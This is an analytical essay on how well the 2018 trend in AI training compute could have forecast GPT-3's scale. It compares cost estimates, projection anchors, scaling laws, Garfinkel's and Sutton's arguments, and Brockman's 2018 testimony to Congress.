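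Strubell and colleagues seem to have made the same mistake in a second estimate for BERT-Base, this time on TPUs. They charge the device price for each of 16 chips and get up to $6,912, but the correct figure would be $1,728. Their GPT-2 estimate is probably right, because they charge for 32 devices even though they write that it trained on 32 chips, and 32 devices have the 256 cores that Synced reports for GPT-2.

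By the Strubell paper's estimate, a search for a better Transformer design would have cost between about $940,000 and $3.2 million on GPUs, but only $44,000 to $147,000 on TPUs. A cost in dollars is therefore a poor measure of computation unless we also know the hardware.

### From one run to a whole project

Schwartz and colleagues give a simple formula for the cost of a result:

cost ∝ E × D × H

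E is the cost of processing one example, D is the size of the training set, and H is the number of experiments. Each price above is for a single experiment (H = 1), but developers train many versions of a model before choosing one.

Strubell and colleagues reviewed their logs from developing a system that analyzes the grammar and meaning of sentences. One training run cost $52 to $175 at cloud prices. The project needed 4,789 runs over six months, which together cost $103,000 to $350,000, about 2,000 times as much as a single run. Buying enough GPUs for the whole project would have cost about $145,000 plus electricity.

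For larger models, the whole project costs a much smaller multiple of a single run. In *The Cost of Training NLP Models*, Sharir, Peleg and Shoham (2020) priced a 1.5-billion-parameter model at $80,000 for one run and $1.6 million for two configurations with ten runs each. For T5, they guessed that the project took two or three full-size runs and hundreds of small ones, and estimated its total cost at about $10 million, at most eight times the price of one run. For GPT-3 and its successors, Cottier and colleagues assumed that the whole project used between 1.2 and 4 times as much computing as the final run.

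The ratio of total development cost to the cost of the final training run falls because developers can do most of their experiments on small models and train the large one only once or twice. A laboratory that cut this ratio from 20 to 2 could afford a final run ten times larger on the same budget.

### Room for a larger language model

Writers in 2019 mostly treated rising costs as a problem for science. Strubell and colleagues warned that university researchers could no longer afford to take part, and proposed that governments fund shared computing centers. In a 2020 version of the paper, *Energy and Policy Considerations for Modern Deep Learning Research*, they printed the same costs alongside OpenAI's compute chart, but did not project what a laboratory might spend next. Schwartz and colleagues emphasized diminishing returns, although they accepted that spending more still improved results.

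Sharir and colleagues at AI21 Labs came closest to a forecast. In April 2020, a month before GPT-3, they saw no end to the use of large models and noted that people were already discussing models with 100 billion parameters. They named several things that might hold costs down, including cheaper computing, more efficient designs and a shortage of useful text. They also thought few companies could afford a project like T5.

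Training costs still left plenty of room for larger language models. At on-demand prices, GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train, while the compute DeepMind used for its Go program AlphaGo Zero in 2017 would have cost $9 million to $35 million. A language model could therefore cost 200 to 800 times as much as GPT-2 without exceeding AlphaGo Zero. Even T5 cost less than AlphaGo Zero to train.

GPT-3 took about twice as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, and *An Overview on Language Models* puts GPT-3's training cost at over $4.6 million. In 2019, several companies could already pay for a model like this if they thought a language model was worth the money, whether or not the compute trend continued. Keeping up with the trend until May 2020 would have cost a billion dollars or more.

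## Whether a trend across all of AI said anything about language models

The third premise is that the growth in training compute would extend to language models. By 2019 several companies could have paid for a model like GPT-3, but they could also have spent the money on image classifiers or another Go program. OpenAI's chart is weak evidence for this premise, because none of its 15 systems was a language model.

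### What was on the chart

OpenAI's chart labels eight systems that worked on images, four that played games, two that translated text and one that transcribed speech. The Go programs used the most compute. Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero, 1,860 petaflop/s-days, is more than 20 times the figure for Google's translation system or Neural Architecture Search, the largest runs outside games.

Google's translation system gave some reason to expect larger language models. It produced text piece by piece, much as a language model does, and Google had trained it with more compute than any image system on the chart. But it learned from sentences that people had already translated, and Google had a popular product to put it into. In 2018 there was no such product for a model that merely continued a text.

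The highest points on OpenAI's chart came from games, the field where compute grew least regularly, so they are a poor guide to any other field. Sevilla and colleagues later split systems from 2009 to 2022 by field. Compute doubled every 4.8 months in language and every 6.0 months in vision, both fairly steadily. For games the central estimate was 4.5 months, but the 95% interval ran from −4.1 to 35.5 months, and a negative doubling time means that compute was shrinking. Sevilla and colleagues suggested that they had too few games, that different games may scale differently, or that researchers had not pushed forward in games as systematically as elsewhere.

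Language did have a trend of its own, then, but most of the evidence for it arrived after 2018.

### What language models used, 2018 to 2020

| Model | Date | Petaflop/s-days | Compared with AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | June 2018 | 0.96 | 1/1,900 |
| BERT-Large | October 2018 | 6.2 | 1/300 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | about 31 | 1/60 |
| RoBERTa-Large | July 2019 | 49 | 1/38 |
| T5-11B | October 2019 | 382 | 1/5 |
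| Meena | January 2020 | about 1,100 | 3/5 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3,640 | 2 |

The GPT figure comes from chip time. OpenAI multiplied 8 GPUs by 30 days, 12 trillion operations per second and 33% utilization, which gives 0.95, or 0.96 if the utilization is exactly a third. (The post calls the chips "P600", but that is a small graphics card with about a tenth of this speed. OpenAI must have meant the P6000.)

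GPT-3's developers worked out the figures for BERT-Large, RoBERTa-Large, T5-11B and GPT-3 by counting operations. BERT-Large is a plain case of the rule from the first section:

6 × 355 million × 250 billion ≈ 5.3 × 10^20 FLOP ≈ 6.2 petaflop/s-days

T5 needs an adjustment. One half of the model reads the input and the other half writes the output, so each token passes through only half of the parameters. The multiplier is therefore three instead of six:

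3 × 11 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP ≈ 382 petaflop/s-days

The developers' figures leave out GPT-2, but the cost of renting hardware to train it gives a rough estimate of its training compute. Strubell and colleagues calculated a cost of $43,008, which corresponds to a week on 32 TPU devices. At 420 trillion operations per second per device and 33% utilization, the training compute comes to about 31 petaflop/s-days.

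Meena is a chatbot that Google trained for 30 days on 2,048 TPU cores. In a comment below his post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) estimated its compute at 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, but he counted four cores per device when these devices have eight. Halving his estimate gives about 1,060 petaflop/s-days. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, place Meena just after AlphaGo Zero in their list of models above 10^23 FLOP, or 1,157 petaflop/s-days, so the actual compute is probably a little higher than the corrected estimate.

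Any of these numbers could be off by a factor of two. Epoch AI estimates that training RoBERTa-Large took 8.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or 98 petaflop/s-days, twice what GPT-3's developers calculated. An error of that size hardly matters beside the growth in training compute from GPT to GPT-3. Compute grew 3,800-fold in 23 months, doubling every 1.9 months, which was faster than OpenAI's trend for all of AI.

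### Three projections for May 2020

Suppose that a forecaster in mid-2018 accepts the 3.4-month doubling time and wants to know how much compute the largest language model will use in May 2020. One option is to start from GPT, which gives 104 petaflop/s-days. Another is to start from AlphaGo Zero, the record run. It is 31 months older than GPT-3, which allows 9.1 doublings:

1,860 × 2^(31/3.4) ≈ 1.03 million petaflop/s-days

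The forecaster could also ignore individual systems and extend the fitted line. Lohn and Musser (2022) did this in *AI and Compute*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) whose title comes from OpenAI. They found that the line reached 20,000 petaflop/s-days on the day of GPT-3's release.

GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days of training compute. At the same growth rate, the projection from GPT is too low by a factor of 35, the one from the fitted line is too high by a factor of 5.5, and the one from AlphaGo Zero is too high by a factor of more than 280.

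Changing the growth rate affects the projections less. The next table repeats them at both ends of the 95% interval that Sevilla and colleagues found when they refitted the 2018 trend. The fitted line's starting value of 36 comes from working back from 20,000 to October 2017 at the original growth rate.

| Anchor | Start | Doubling every 2.8 months | Every 3.4 months | Every 6.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
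| GPT, June 2018 | 0.96 | 285 | 104 | 13 |
| Fitted line, October 2017 | 36 | 77,000 | 20,000 | 1,200 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 1,860 | 4.0 million | 1.03 million | 60,000 |

Using the slowest growth rate instead of the fastest divides the projection by 23 for GPT and by 67 for the other two anchors. Using GPT as the anchor instead of AlphaGo Zero, at the same growth rate, divides it by almost 10,000.

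This happens because the anchor and the growth rate enter the projection differently:

projection = anchor × 2^(months ahead / doubling time)

An error in a forecast's starting point affects the whole forecast from the first day, while an error in the growth rate builds up over time. AlphaGo Zero, in October 2017, used about 50 times more compute than the fitted trend line implied, and GPT, in June 2018, used about 190 times less. The actual difference between the two runs was 1,900-fold. With doubling times between 2.8 and 6.2 months, uncertainty about the growth rate would take more than four and a half years to produce a difference that large. In a two-year forecast, whether compute doubled every 3.4 or every 4.5 months therefore mattered much less than the choice of starting point.

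The choice of anchor depends on how far below the record language models are assumed to be by May 2020. Starting from GPT assumes that they stay about as far behind as they were, while using the whole fitted line assumes that they catch up completely. They did catch up, but the record had grown more slowly than the line, so GPT-3's training compute fell between the two projections.

*The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, counted GPT-3 as a success for the trend because its compute reached "the predicted thousands of petaflop/s-days range". The trend line was at 20,000 petaflop/s-days, 5.5 times GPT-3's compute, though that gap looks small on a chart that spans eight orders of magnitude. As the table shows, GPT-3 is compatible with the fitted line, given how loosely the data fixed the line's slope, but 1,200 or 77,000 petaflop/s-days would have been compatible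 too.

### An argument that needs no projection

A better reason to expect much larger language models was that one lab had already paid for far more computation to train a different kind of system. By mid-2018, DeepMind had used 1,860 petaflop/s-days to train AlphaGo Zero, about 1,900 times the 0.96 that OpenAI had used to train GPT.

AlphaGo Zero's training compute was within a factor of two of GPT-3's. People could therefore have predicted a language model on roughly GPT-3's scale without assuming that chips would get cheaper, that budgets would rise or that an exponential trend would last another two years.

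Disputes about AlphaGo Zero also affect the gap less than they affected the slope of the trend. Somebody paid for the chips that played the simulated games, whether or not those games count as training, so the full amount of compute is the right figure for judging what a laboratory could afford. Lyzhov's estimate for AlphaGo Zero is somewhat higher than Carey's. He found that GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which would widen the gap to a factor of about 2,500.

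GPT was large for its field, so the gap is not the result of picking an unusually small language model. OpenAI listed the month of training on eight GPUs among the project's drawbacks, calling it "an expensive pre-training step", and noted that many earlier approaches trained small models on a single GPU. One exception was SNM-skip, a Google language model from December 2014, which Epoch AI's table lists at 3.0 × 10^20 FLOP, or 3.5 petaflop/s-days. The gap is still more than 500-fold when measured from that model.

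One weakness is that some kinds of training can use large amounts of compute more easily than others. DeepMind's machines could play thousands of separate games at once. Chips that train a single large network have to exchange results constantly, and a network too big for one chip has to be split among several. Li (2020), in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, points out that GPT-3 needs about ten times the memory of the largest GPU then on sale. OpenAI had to divide both the layers of the model and the individual multiplications within each layer among many chips. Matching AlphaGo Zero's training compute in a month would have taken about 15,500 GPUs like the eight that trained GPT. Two years later, OpenAI trained GPT-3 with 10,000 faster GPUs, in a machine that Lohn and Musser rank as effectively one of the five largest supercomputers in the world.

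In May 2018 OpenAI described AlphaGo Zero as the most visible example of computing on this scale. It wrote that "many other applications at this scale are now algorithmically possible", but didn't name language models among them.

### Affordable and worth buying

The argument shows that a company could have trained a far larger language model, but not that any company would have wanted to. DeepMind's Go programs brought it worldwide attention, which Sevilla and colleagues think might have justified the cost. A somewhat better text predictor might have brought very little attention. One commenter on Lyzhov's post objected that research money is finite and "massive single models need to have a purpose", either revenue or an experiment in which the larger size matters.

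The record of the next two years supports this objection. Google owned DeepMind and designed the chips that AlphaGo Zero ran on. A year after AlphaGo Zero, Google published BERT-Large, which used a 300th as much compute. Two years after AlphaGo Zero, it published T5, which used a fifth as much. According to Rahman and colleagues, no language model passed 10^23 FLOP until Meena in 2020. Google could have trained a language model at that scale more than two years earlier than it did.

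The best evidence in mid-2018 that the trend was relevant to language models was in OpenAI's post about GPT. After the month of training on raw text, OpenAI adjusted the model to a range of tests with small sets of labeled examples, and it beat the best previous result on 11 of 14 datasets. OpenAI noted that the expensive first training step "only has to be done once". Because the cost of a language model can be spread over every task that involves text, a larger budget is easier to defend than it is for a program that only plays Go.

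Language models also had a large supply of training examples, because they could learn from raw text, which needs no human labels. OpenAI wrote that this approach "scales well with current trends of increasing compute". It had used only a few thousand books, about 5 gigabytes of text, and saw "significant room for improvement" from more compute and data. OpenAI published this direct link between the growth in compute and language models less than a month after the compute analysis.

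These are reasons to expect that somebody would try models considerably larger than GPT and go further if the results were good, but they don't show when. In June 2018, someone who reasoned this way could reasonably have thought it likely that a language model would use 100 times GPT's compute within two years. T5 passed that level in 16 months. A 1,000-fold increase was less certain, because it depended on what the models in between could do.

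### How language models caught up

Epoch AI later found that training compute for notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year, with a 90% interval of 7.4 to 12.2, between June 2017, when the Transformer appeared, and May 2024. That is about twice as fast as for notable AI models in general. Epoch AI suggests that training compute for language models started low, rose toward that of the largest AI training runs as language models became popular, and grew more slowly once it reached that level.

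The slowdown shows up among the ten largest language models at any given time. Growth in their training compute fell to about 5.0 times a year around June 2020, close to the release of GPT-3. The 90% interval for the date runs from April 2019 to December 2021, and the interval for the later growth rate runs from 3.1 to 7.3 times a year. A trend line with a sudden jump in mid-2020 fits the data about equally well and gives later growth of 6.7 times a year. Among all notable language models, a single constant rate fits best and there is no clear slowdown.

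Still, the explanation fits the two years before GPT-3. Language models could close a 1,900-fold gap with the largest training runs quickly because the money, the chips and much of the engineering already existed. Once that gap is closed, a larger language model requires a larger training run than any before it, so the compute used for language models can grow no faster than the record for all of AI.

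OpenAI's growth rate of 11.5 times a year was close to the rate for language models, but partly by luck. OpenAI had measured how fast the record for training compute was rising, while language models grew quickly because they were far below that record. Even the right rate would have given far too low a projection from GPT. At Epoch AI's rate of 9.5 times a year, GPT's 0.96 petaflop/s-days would have become about 72 by May 2020, a fiftieth of what GPT-3 used. The projection falls short because Epoch AI's rate describes the whole field, whereas OpenAI went in two years from a run on a single machine to the largest run in the world.

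### From compute to parameters

Even a perfect forecast of compute would have left the size of the model open without a rule for dividing the compute between parameters and tokens. Researchers usually write such a rule as a power of compute:

parameters ∝ compute^a, and therefore tokens ∝ compute^(1 − a)

In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues estimated that, to minimize prediction error for a given amount of compute, the number of parameters should grow as compute to the power of about 0.73. With ten times the compute, a laboratory should then use 10^0.73 ≈ 5.4 times the parameters and only 1.9 times the text. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind estimated an exponent of about 0.5 in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced the model Chinchilla. With that exponent, parameters and text should both grow 3.2 times when compute grows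 tenfold.

The difference is modest for one tenfold step and large over the whole gap between GPT and AlphaGo Zero:

| Increase in compute | Parameters only | Kaplan's rule | Chinchilla's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 times | 5.4 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 100 times | 29 times | 10 times |
| 1,900 times | 1,900 times | 250 times | 44 times |

GPT had about 117 million parameters. With AlphaGo Zero's compute, its successor would have had about 5 billion parameters under Chinchilla's rule, 29 billion under Kaplan's, and 220 billion if OpenAI had used all the extra compute to make the model larger. Even the smallest of these would have been far larger than GPT, but it would not have stood out in 2020, when Microsoft had already built a model with 17 billion parameters.

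Neither rule had been published in mid-2018, and laboratories didn't follow them closely afterwards. From BERT-Large to GPT-3, compute rose 590 times, parameters 490 times and training tokens only 1.2 times. With the same increase in compute, scaling up BERT-Large by Kaplan's rule would give a model of about 37 billion parameters, and Chinchilla's rule would give fewer than 9 billion. This comparison slightly overstates the departure from Kaplan's rule, because BERT-Large had seen a lot of text for its size and part of the increase in parameters made up for that. Li observed in June 2020 that the largest language models had been growing at least tenfold a year in parameters. That growth was possible because developers spent most of the extra compute on size.

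Google trained Meena with roughly 30% of the compute used for GPT-3 but gave it only 2.6 billion parameters, about a 67th as many. It used the compute to train Meena on more data instead, running trillions of tokens through it, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3.

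## Whether growing inputs are evidence of growing ability

The fourth premise is that training a language model with far more compute would make it far more capable. OpenAI's 2018 post addresses this only by remarking that, in many current domains, more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance".

The post has no performance figures to support this. Its chart plots compute against time, and a similar chart of performance would have been hard to draw because no common scale covers image classifiers, translation systems and Go programs. The chart also includes only well-known systems, so a huge training run that achieved nothing would probably be missing.

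OpenAI also hedged the claim, saying that massive compute "sometimes just exposes the shortcomings of our current algorithms" and that past trends can't be used to predict what will happen while the growth continues. It listed the variational autoencoder, a kind of model that can generate images, among the important results from small training runs. Training it took less than 0.0000055 petaflop/s-days, about a thousandth of what AlexNet used.

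### Garfinkel's reply

The growth in compute might even be bad news for AI progress, as Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* (2018). Ben Garfinkel was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. His argument, which he revised slightly in February 2019, goes roughly like this:

1. Compute in the largest runs had been growing faster than people thought.
2. The progress they had seen was the same as before, so each increase in compute had bought less of it than they thought.
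3. Such fast growth is also harder to sustain. (Here Garfinkel cites Carey's cost limits.)
4. If compute is one of the main drivers of progress, then progress should slow down fairly soon, and AI will be less advanced at that point than people had expected.

Garfinkel considered it more or less the default to read rising inputs as a bad sign, because people nearly always read them that way in other fields. The drug industry, for example, worries about "Eroom's law" (Moore spelled backwards), the observation that new drugs arrive at a steady rate even though research spending grows exponentially and the technology for finding drugs keeps improving. He also cited work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that discusses agriculture and semiconductor manufacturing in similar terms. He wrote that anyone who wants to treat AI differently should have clear and compelling reasons.

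The semiconductor example also shows that falling returns are compatible with a lot of progress, as long as somebody keeps paying for the research. Chipmakers needed more and more research to keep Moore's law going, but they kept it going for decades, and their customers got vastly better computers.

### The same progress divided by more doublings

Suppose the best AI systems gained 36 points on some test between 2012 and 2018. One forecaster assumes that the compute used in the largest training runs grew in line with Moore's law. Another has read OpenAI's post and knows that compute grew much faster, say by doubling every four months.

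| | Assumes doubling every 24 months | Knows it was every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings in six years | 3 | 18 |
| Points per doubling | 12 | 2 |
| Points a year if growth continues as each believes it has | 6 | 6 |
| Points a year if compute doubles every 24 months | 6 | 1 |

Suppose that laboratories keep up the fast growth for three more years and then slow to the rate of Moore's law. The better-informed forecaster expects 18 points in those three years and 7 in the following seven, or 25 in a decade, while the other still expects 60.

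If the fast growth could last the whole decade, both would expect 60 points, and learning about the growth would change nothing. The pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on its ending before the decade does. Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter 38*, made a similar point about forecasts that extrapolate the rate of progress. To a first approximation, OpenAI's data shouldn't affect these forecasts, because they don't use compute, but on a closer look it should make them more pessimistic, for Garfinkel's reasons. This applies only to forecasters whom the data surprised, since anyone who already knew the laboratories' hardware budgets had nothing to revise.

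The example also attributes all progress to compute. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* later found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance had halved every 16 months since 2012 as algorithms improved. That is 0.75 halvings a year, while compute in the largest runs doubled about 3.5 times a year. If halving the compute required contributes as much to progress as doubling the compute used, growth in compute accounts for about four fifths of the combined gain. Progress would then slow to about 30% of its earlier rate when compute growth falls back to the pace of Moore's law, instead of to a sixth as in the example. This figure is rough because it applies efficiency gains on one image task to all of AI.

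Some people doubted that compute was the main constraint. Shah summarized a post by a writer called Kythe, who noted that researchers often ignore known ways to train faster and search for good settings by trying every combination on a grid. Researchers who waste compute in these ways presumably aren't short of it. Shah replied that academics expect progress to come from new ideas, which they can test with little compute. He thought compute was scarce mainly for large unsolved problems, and that ImageNet, an image-recognition test many researchers worked on, was no longer one of them.

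Garfinkel's argument is weaker for language models than for AI as a whole. GPT's training compute was nearly 11 doublings below AlphaGo Zero's, so language models could have kept growing quickly for years even if the record for training compute had stopped rising in 2018. Garfinkel also noted that OpenAI's data cover only the best-funded projects, so they are little evidence about future progress if the compute available to a typical talented researcher matters more.

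### Could the progress have been larger than it looked?

The second step of Garfinkel's argument takes past progress as known. *On AI and Compute* (2019), an essay on LessWrong, questions this with a simple equation:

capability = compute × algorithms

If compute turns out to be higher than we thought, either the algorithms are worse than we thought or the systems are more capable. According to the essay, lowering our estimate of the algorithms is probably the right default. But nobody can measure capability precisely, so there is some room to raise our estimate of it instead.

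We can't take the equation too literally. Compute grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, and algorithms presumably didn't get worse, so by this equation capability also grew at least 300,000-fold. "Capability" here means little more than compute adjusted for efficiency, and we still don't know how much useful ability that produces. A commenter on the essay also pointed out that the return on additional compute is little evidence of how good current algorithms are.

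### Arguing from a threshold

In a note to his post, Garfinkel considers another argument for the optimistic conclusion. Someone making it would first estimate the minimum compute needed for a system that can do what a human brain does, without relying on the current returns to compute. They would then show that this much compute will become available before growth stops, and that having it would be nearly enough to quickly train systems that can do a large share of what people do. If all three steps work, OpenAI's data are good news for progress, because the threshold might be reached in five years instead of ten.

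This argument avoids the problem of low returns. Past doublings may have produced little improvement, but that doesn't matter much if the important gains come near the threshold. But Garfinkel thought it very difficult to make all three parts convincing.

Carey had supplied numbers for the first two parts in July 2018. His main milestone is a simulated human childhood, meaning the compute required to run a simulation of a brain for 18 years. The median of the estimates he used is 10^18 operations per second, or 1,000 petaflop/s:

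1,000 petaflop/s × 365 days × 18 years ≈ 6.6 million petaflop/s-days

Carey rounds this to 7 million, about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Starting from AlphaGo Zero and doubling every 3.4 months, the largest run would reach that amount in early 2021. Carey gives two more milestones. The first allows for AI learning more slowly than people do. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to become superhuman, and a person playing one game an hour would take nearly 300 years to play that many. The second is a simulation of a billion years of nervous system evolution.

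| Milestone, in petaflop/s-days | Lowest estimate | Median | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human childhood, 18 years | 200 | 7 million | 7 × 10^13 |
| Time to play AlphaGo Zero's games, about 300 years | 3,100 | 100 million | 10^15 |
| Evolution of nervous systems | 3 × 10^21 | – | 3 × 10^31 |

The estimates for a childhood span more than 11 orders of magnitude, mostly because they assume different levels of detail. The highest one simulates the brain's chemistry. At the 2018 growth rate, getting from the lowest estimate to the highest would take almost 11 years, and at the rate of Moore's law about 77 years. (Carey links the median to a standard model of how neurons fire, but the numbers in his footnote multiply to 1.2 × 10^17 operations per second, not 10^18. With that figure, the milestone would be about 790,000 petaflop/s-days, and the trend would reach it ten months sooner.)

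*On AI and Compute* favors the lower estimates. We want to know how much useful computation a brain does, which may be far less than simulating one would take. The essay uses figures from the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who compared parts of the nervous system, such as the retina, with programs that do similar work. Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 operations per second lowers the childhood milestone to about 66,000 petaflop/s-days.

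But Moravec's estimate, the lowest in Carey's range, puts the milestone at about 200 petaflop/s-days, and AlphaGo Zero, which could only play Go, had already used nine times that in 2017. Either that estimate is too low or compute alone is far from sufficient. Carey also explicitly assumes an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person, similar built-in knowledge and similar data, and OpenAI's trend provides no evidence about any of these.

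The essay also answers this by comparing AlphaZero's compute with a blackbird's brain, based on the number of neurons in the cortex. If that comparison is fair, the next few steps toward human scale could bring more impressive gains than the earlier ones. A reader asked whether Garfinkel would be right if we could measure how far AI still was from human-level ability. The essay's author agreed, provided people already knew AI's position and rate of progress on that measure before OpenAI published its data. The two sides disagree mostly about whether current progress or compute is the better yardstick.

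Carey also suggested a check that doesn't require estimates about the brain, which is to ask whether artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the range of human abilities) is as close to AlphaGo Zero as AlphaGo Zero was to AlexNet. Anyone who thinks it is further away should expect it to take more than six years.

None of this gave much reason to expect a more capable language model by 2020. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days of training compute, nearly 2,000 times less than Carey's median milestone, and a threshold argument is no basis for predicting what a system that far below the threshold can do.

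### What a performance trend adds

Some evidence on performance was already available when OpenAI published its post. In December 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, which measured how error falls as training sets grow. They divided large datasets into pieces, each about twice the size of the one before. For each piece, they looked for the model size that worked best and tested that model on examples it hadn't seen. The project took about 50 years of GPU time.

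In every field they tried, error followed a power law: multiplying the data by a fixed factor reduced the error by a fixed percentage. Better model designs lowered the whole curve but didn't make it steeper. The steepness varied enormously between fields:

| Field | Exponent | Error with 10 times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, predicting words | −0.066 | 14% lower | 36,000 times |
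| Language, predicting characters | −0.094 | 19% lower | 1,600 times |
| Translation | −0.128 | 26% lower | 225 times |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 50% lower | 10 times |
| Image classification | −0.309 | 51% lower | 9 times |

The rows don't all use the same error measure, so small differences between them mean little. But the results for language and images differ widely even on the same measure. Someone who judged the benefits of compute by the image systems on OpenAI's chart would have expected far too much from language models, at least on this kind of score.

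These results concern data, but we can convert them to compute using model size. The size of the best word model grew roughly as the data to the power of 0.69. Since compute is proportional to data times model size, training on ten times the data takes about 49 times the compute and reduces error by 14%. Hestness and colleagues recognized that such curves could be used to project the compute required for a given accuracy. A reader in 2018 could have done this for language models, although the largest word dataset in the study had fewer than half a billion words.

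Written out in full, with compute C in petaflop/s-days, the law that Kaplan and colleagues published in January 2020 is:

loss ≈ (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

At 31 petaflop/s-days, roughly what GPT-2 used, the scaling law predicts a loss of 2.24. At 1,860 petaflop/s-days, the compute used for AlphaGo Zero, it predicts 1.82. The typical chance that the model assigns to the correct next token therefore rises from about 11% to 16%. A single training run could prove this forecast wrong, and nobody could have derived it from OpenAI's 2018 trend.

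In "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their formulas for predicting loss would start to contradict one another at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of training compute and must break down at or before that point. They thought the figure could be ten times too high or too low, and GPT-3's training compute fell within that range. They also didn't know whether lower loss would make models better at useful tasks, and suggested that smooth improvements in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in ability.

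The power law partly supports Garfinkel. Returns do diminish, since halving the loss at this exponent takes about a million times the compute. But they diminish at a steady rate, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the returns stopping in the range they tested. They concluded that larger models would continue to perform better. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* now describes the link between inputs and performance much more firmly than OpenAI did in 2018, saying that more compute, power and data have "consistently led to better performance".

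The input trend by itself supports one conclusion, that larger training runs were likely. Laboratories had repeatedly paid for them, which suggests that the people who knew the results best expected more to be worthwhile. But they could have been wrong, or paying for publicity. To show that a larger run is worth its cost, we need to know how much the extra compute improves the model and what that improvement is worth to somebody. Kaplan and colleagues answered part of the first question but did not answer the second.

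### Sutton's argument from cheaper computation

In *The Bitter Lesson* (March 2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a more general case for the fourth premise. He argued that the main lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the end. In his account, researchers keep building their own knowledge of a problem into their systems. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and eventually a method that relies on large-scale search or learning overtakes those systems.

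Sutton gives four examples. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features replaced methods that relied on features people had designed.

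Sutton's argument doesn't depend on the 2018 trend. OpenAI described a rapid increase in spending on the largest training runs, whereas Sutton relies on computation getting cheaper. Garfinkel's point about sustainability therefore doesn't undermine Sutton's argument, because prices can keep falling after budgets stop growing. The argument also favors language models, which learn from raw text with little built-in knowledge of grammar or meaning.

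But Sutton chose examples in which methods that used more computation succeeded, and he compares methods without estimating how much ability a given amount of compute produces. His only timescale is "a slightly longer time than a typical research project". If a dollar buys twice as much computation every two years, a laboratory that spent no more than GPT had cost would have had to wait almost 24 years to train GPT-3.

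## How OpenAI and outside observers used the trend before GPT-3

On June 26, 2018, six weeks after OpenAI published its analysis of training compute, Greg Brockman presented the trend to two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives. He wanted to persuade them that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive sooner than most people expected. He submitted a written statement and then spoke for about five minutes, and his predictions differed noticeably between the two.

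### What Brockman told Congress

The written version of *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* describes the 3.5-month doubling time and adds "We expect this trend to continue", but gives no time frame. A few sentences later, Brockman makes the weaker claim that current computing methods allow "substantial increases in compute each year" for at least five years.

The official transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), confirms the stronger version that Carey quoted. After giving the doubling time, Brockman told the subcommittees that "we expect this to continue for the next five years", using only proven hardware. He may simply have run two written sentences together to save time. The result was a much bolder forecast:

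| Statement | Growth rate | Period | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written: OpenAI expects the trend to continue | Doubling every 3.5 months | None | Slower growth, but there is no date by which to judge |
| Written: current methods allow substantial increases | None | At least five years | Only evidence that such increases had become impossible |
| Spoken: OpenAI expects the trend to continue for five years | Doubling every 3.5 months | To June 2023 | A largest run far below about 145,000 times the 2018 level |

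Applying Brockman's spoken forecast to AlphaGo Zero's 1,860 petaflop/s-days gives about 270 million petaflop/s-days. No known run came near that by June 2023. Brockman clearly meant the full rate, because he compared the growth to a phone battery whose life goes from 800 years to 100 million years over the next five years, a 125,000-fold increase.

He didn't tell the subcommittees who would pay for this. In his written statement, he called compute an "incoming tsunami" and pointed to more than 45 startups that were building AI hardware. Carey's cost calculation, published the next month, was partly a reply to this optimism.

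Brockman drew a cautious conclusion from the bold forecast. Representative Daniel Lipinski asked why he expected AGI earlier than the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose experts thought it was decades away, if it was possible at all. Brockman answered that compute was on course to grow by about ten orders of magnitude, so nobody could confidently rule AGI out. He also said that while hardware grew this fast, "we're in a fog" and it was hard to make confident projections. Tim Persons, the GAO's chief scientist, didn't dispute the growth in computing, but he doubted that it would soon lead to general AI, because human intelligence is hard to imitate and even to define.

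Language models came up only as an example of progress on data. Brockman mentioned a recent network, evidently the first GPT, that had learned from 7,000 books. A day earlier, in VentureBeat's *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence* (2018), he had said that such models would lead to a system that could read the internet. This was a fair hint of OpenAI's direction, and GPT-2 learned from internet text eight months later. But he didn't say how large such a system would be or when it would appear.

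### Plans older than the published trend

OpenAI was looking for far more computing power well before May 2018. Much of the evidence comes from the many internal emails made public through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018. OpenAI released other emails in its own defense. Both sides had reasons to be selective, so a missing email proves little, but the dates on the released ones are still useful.

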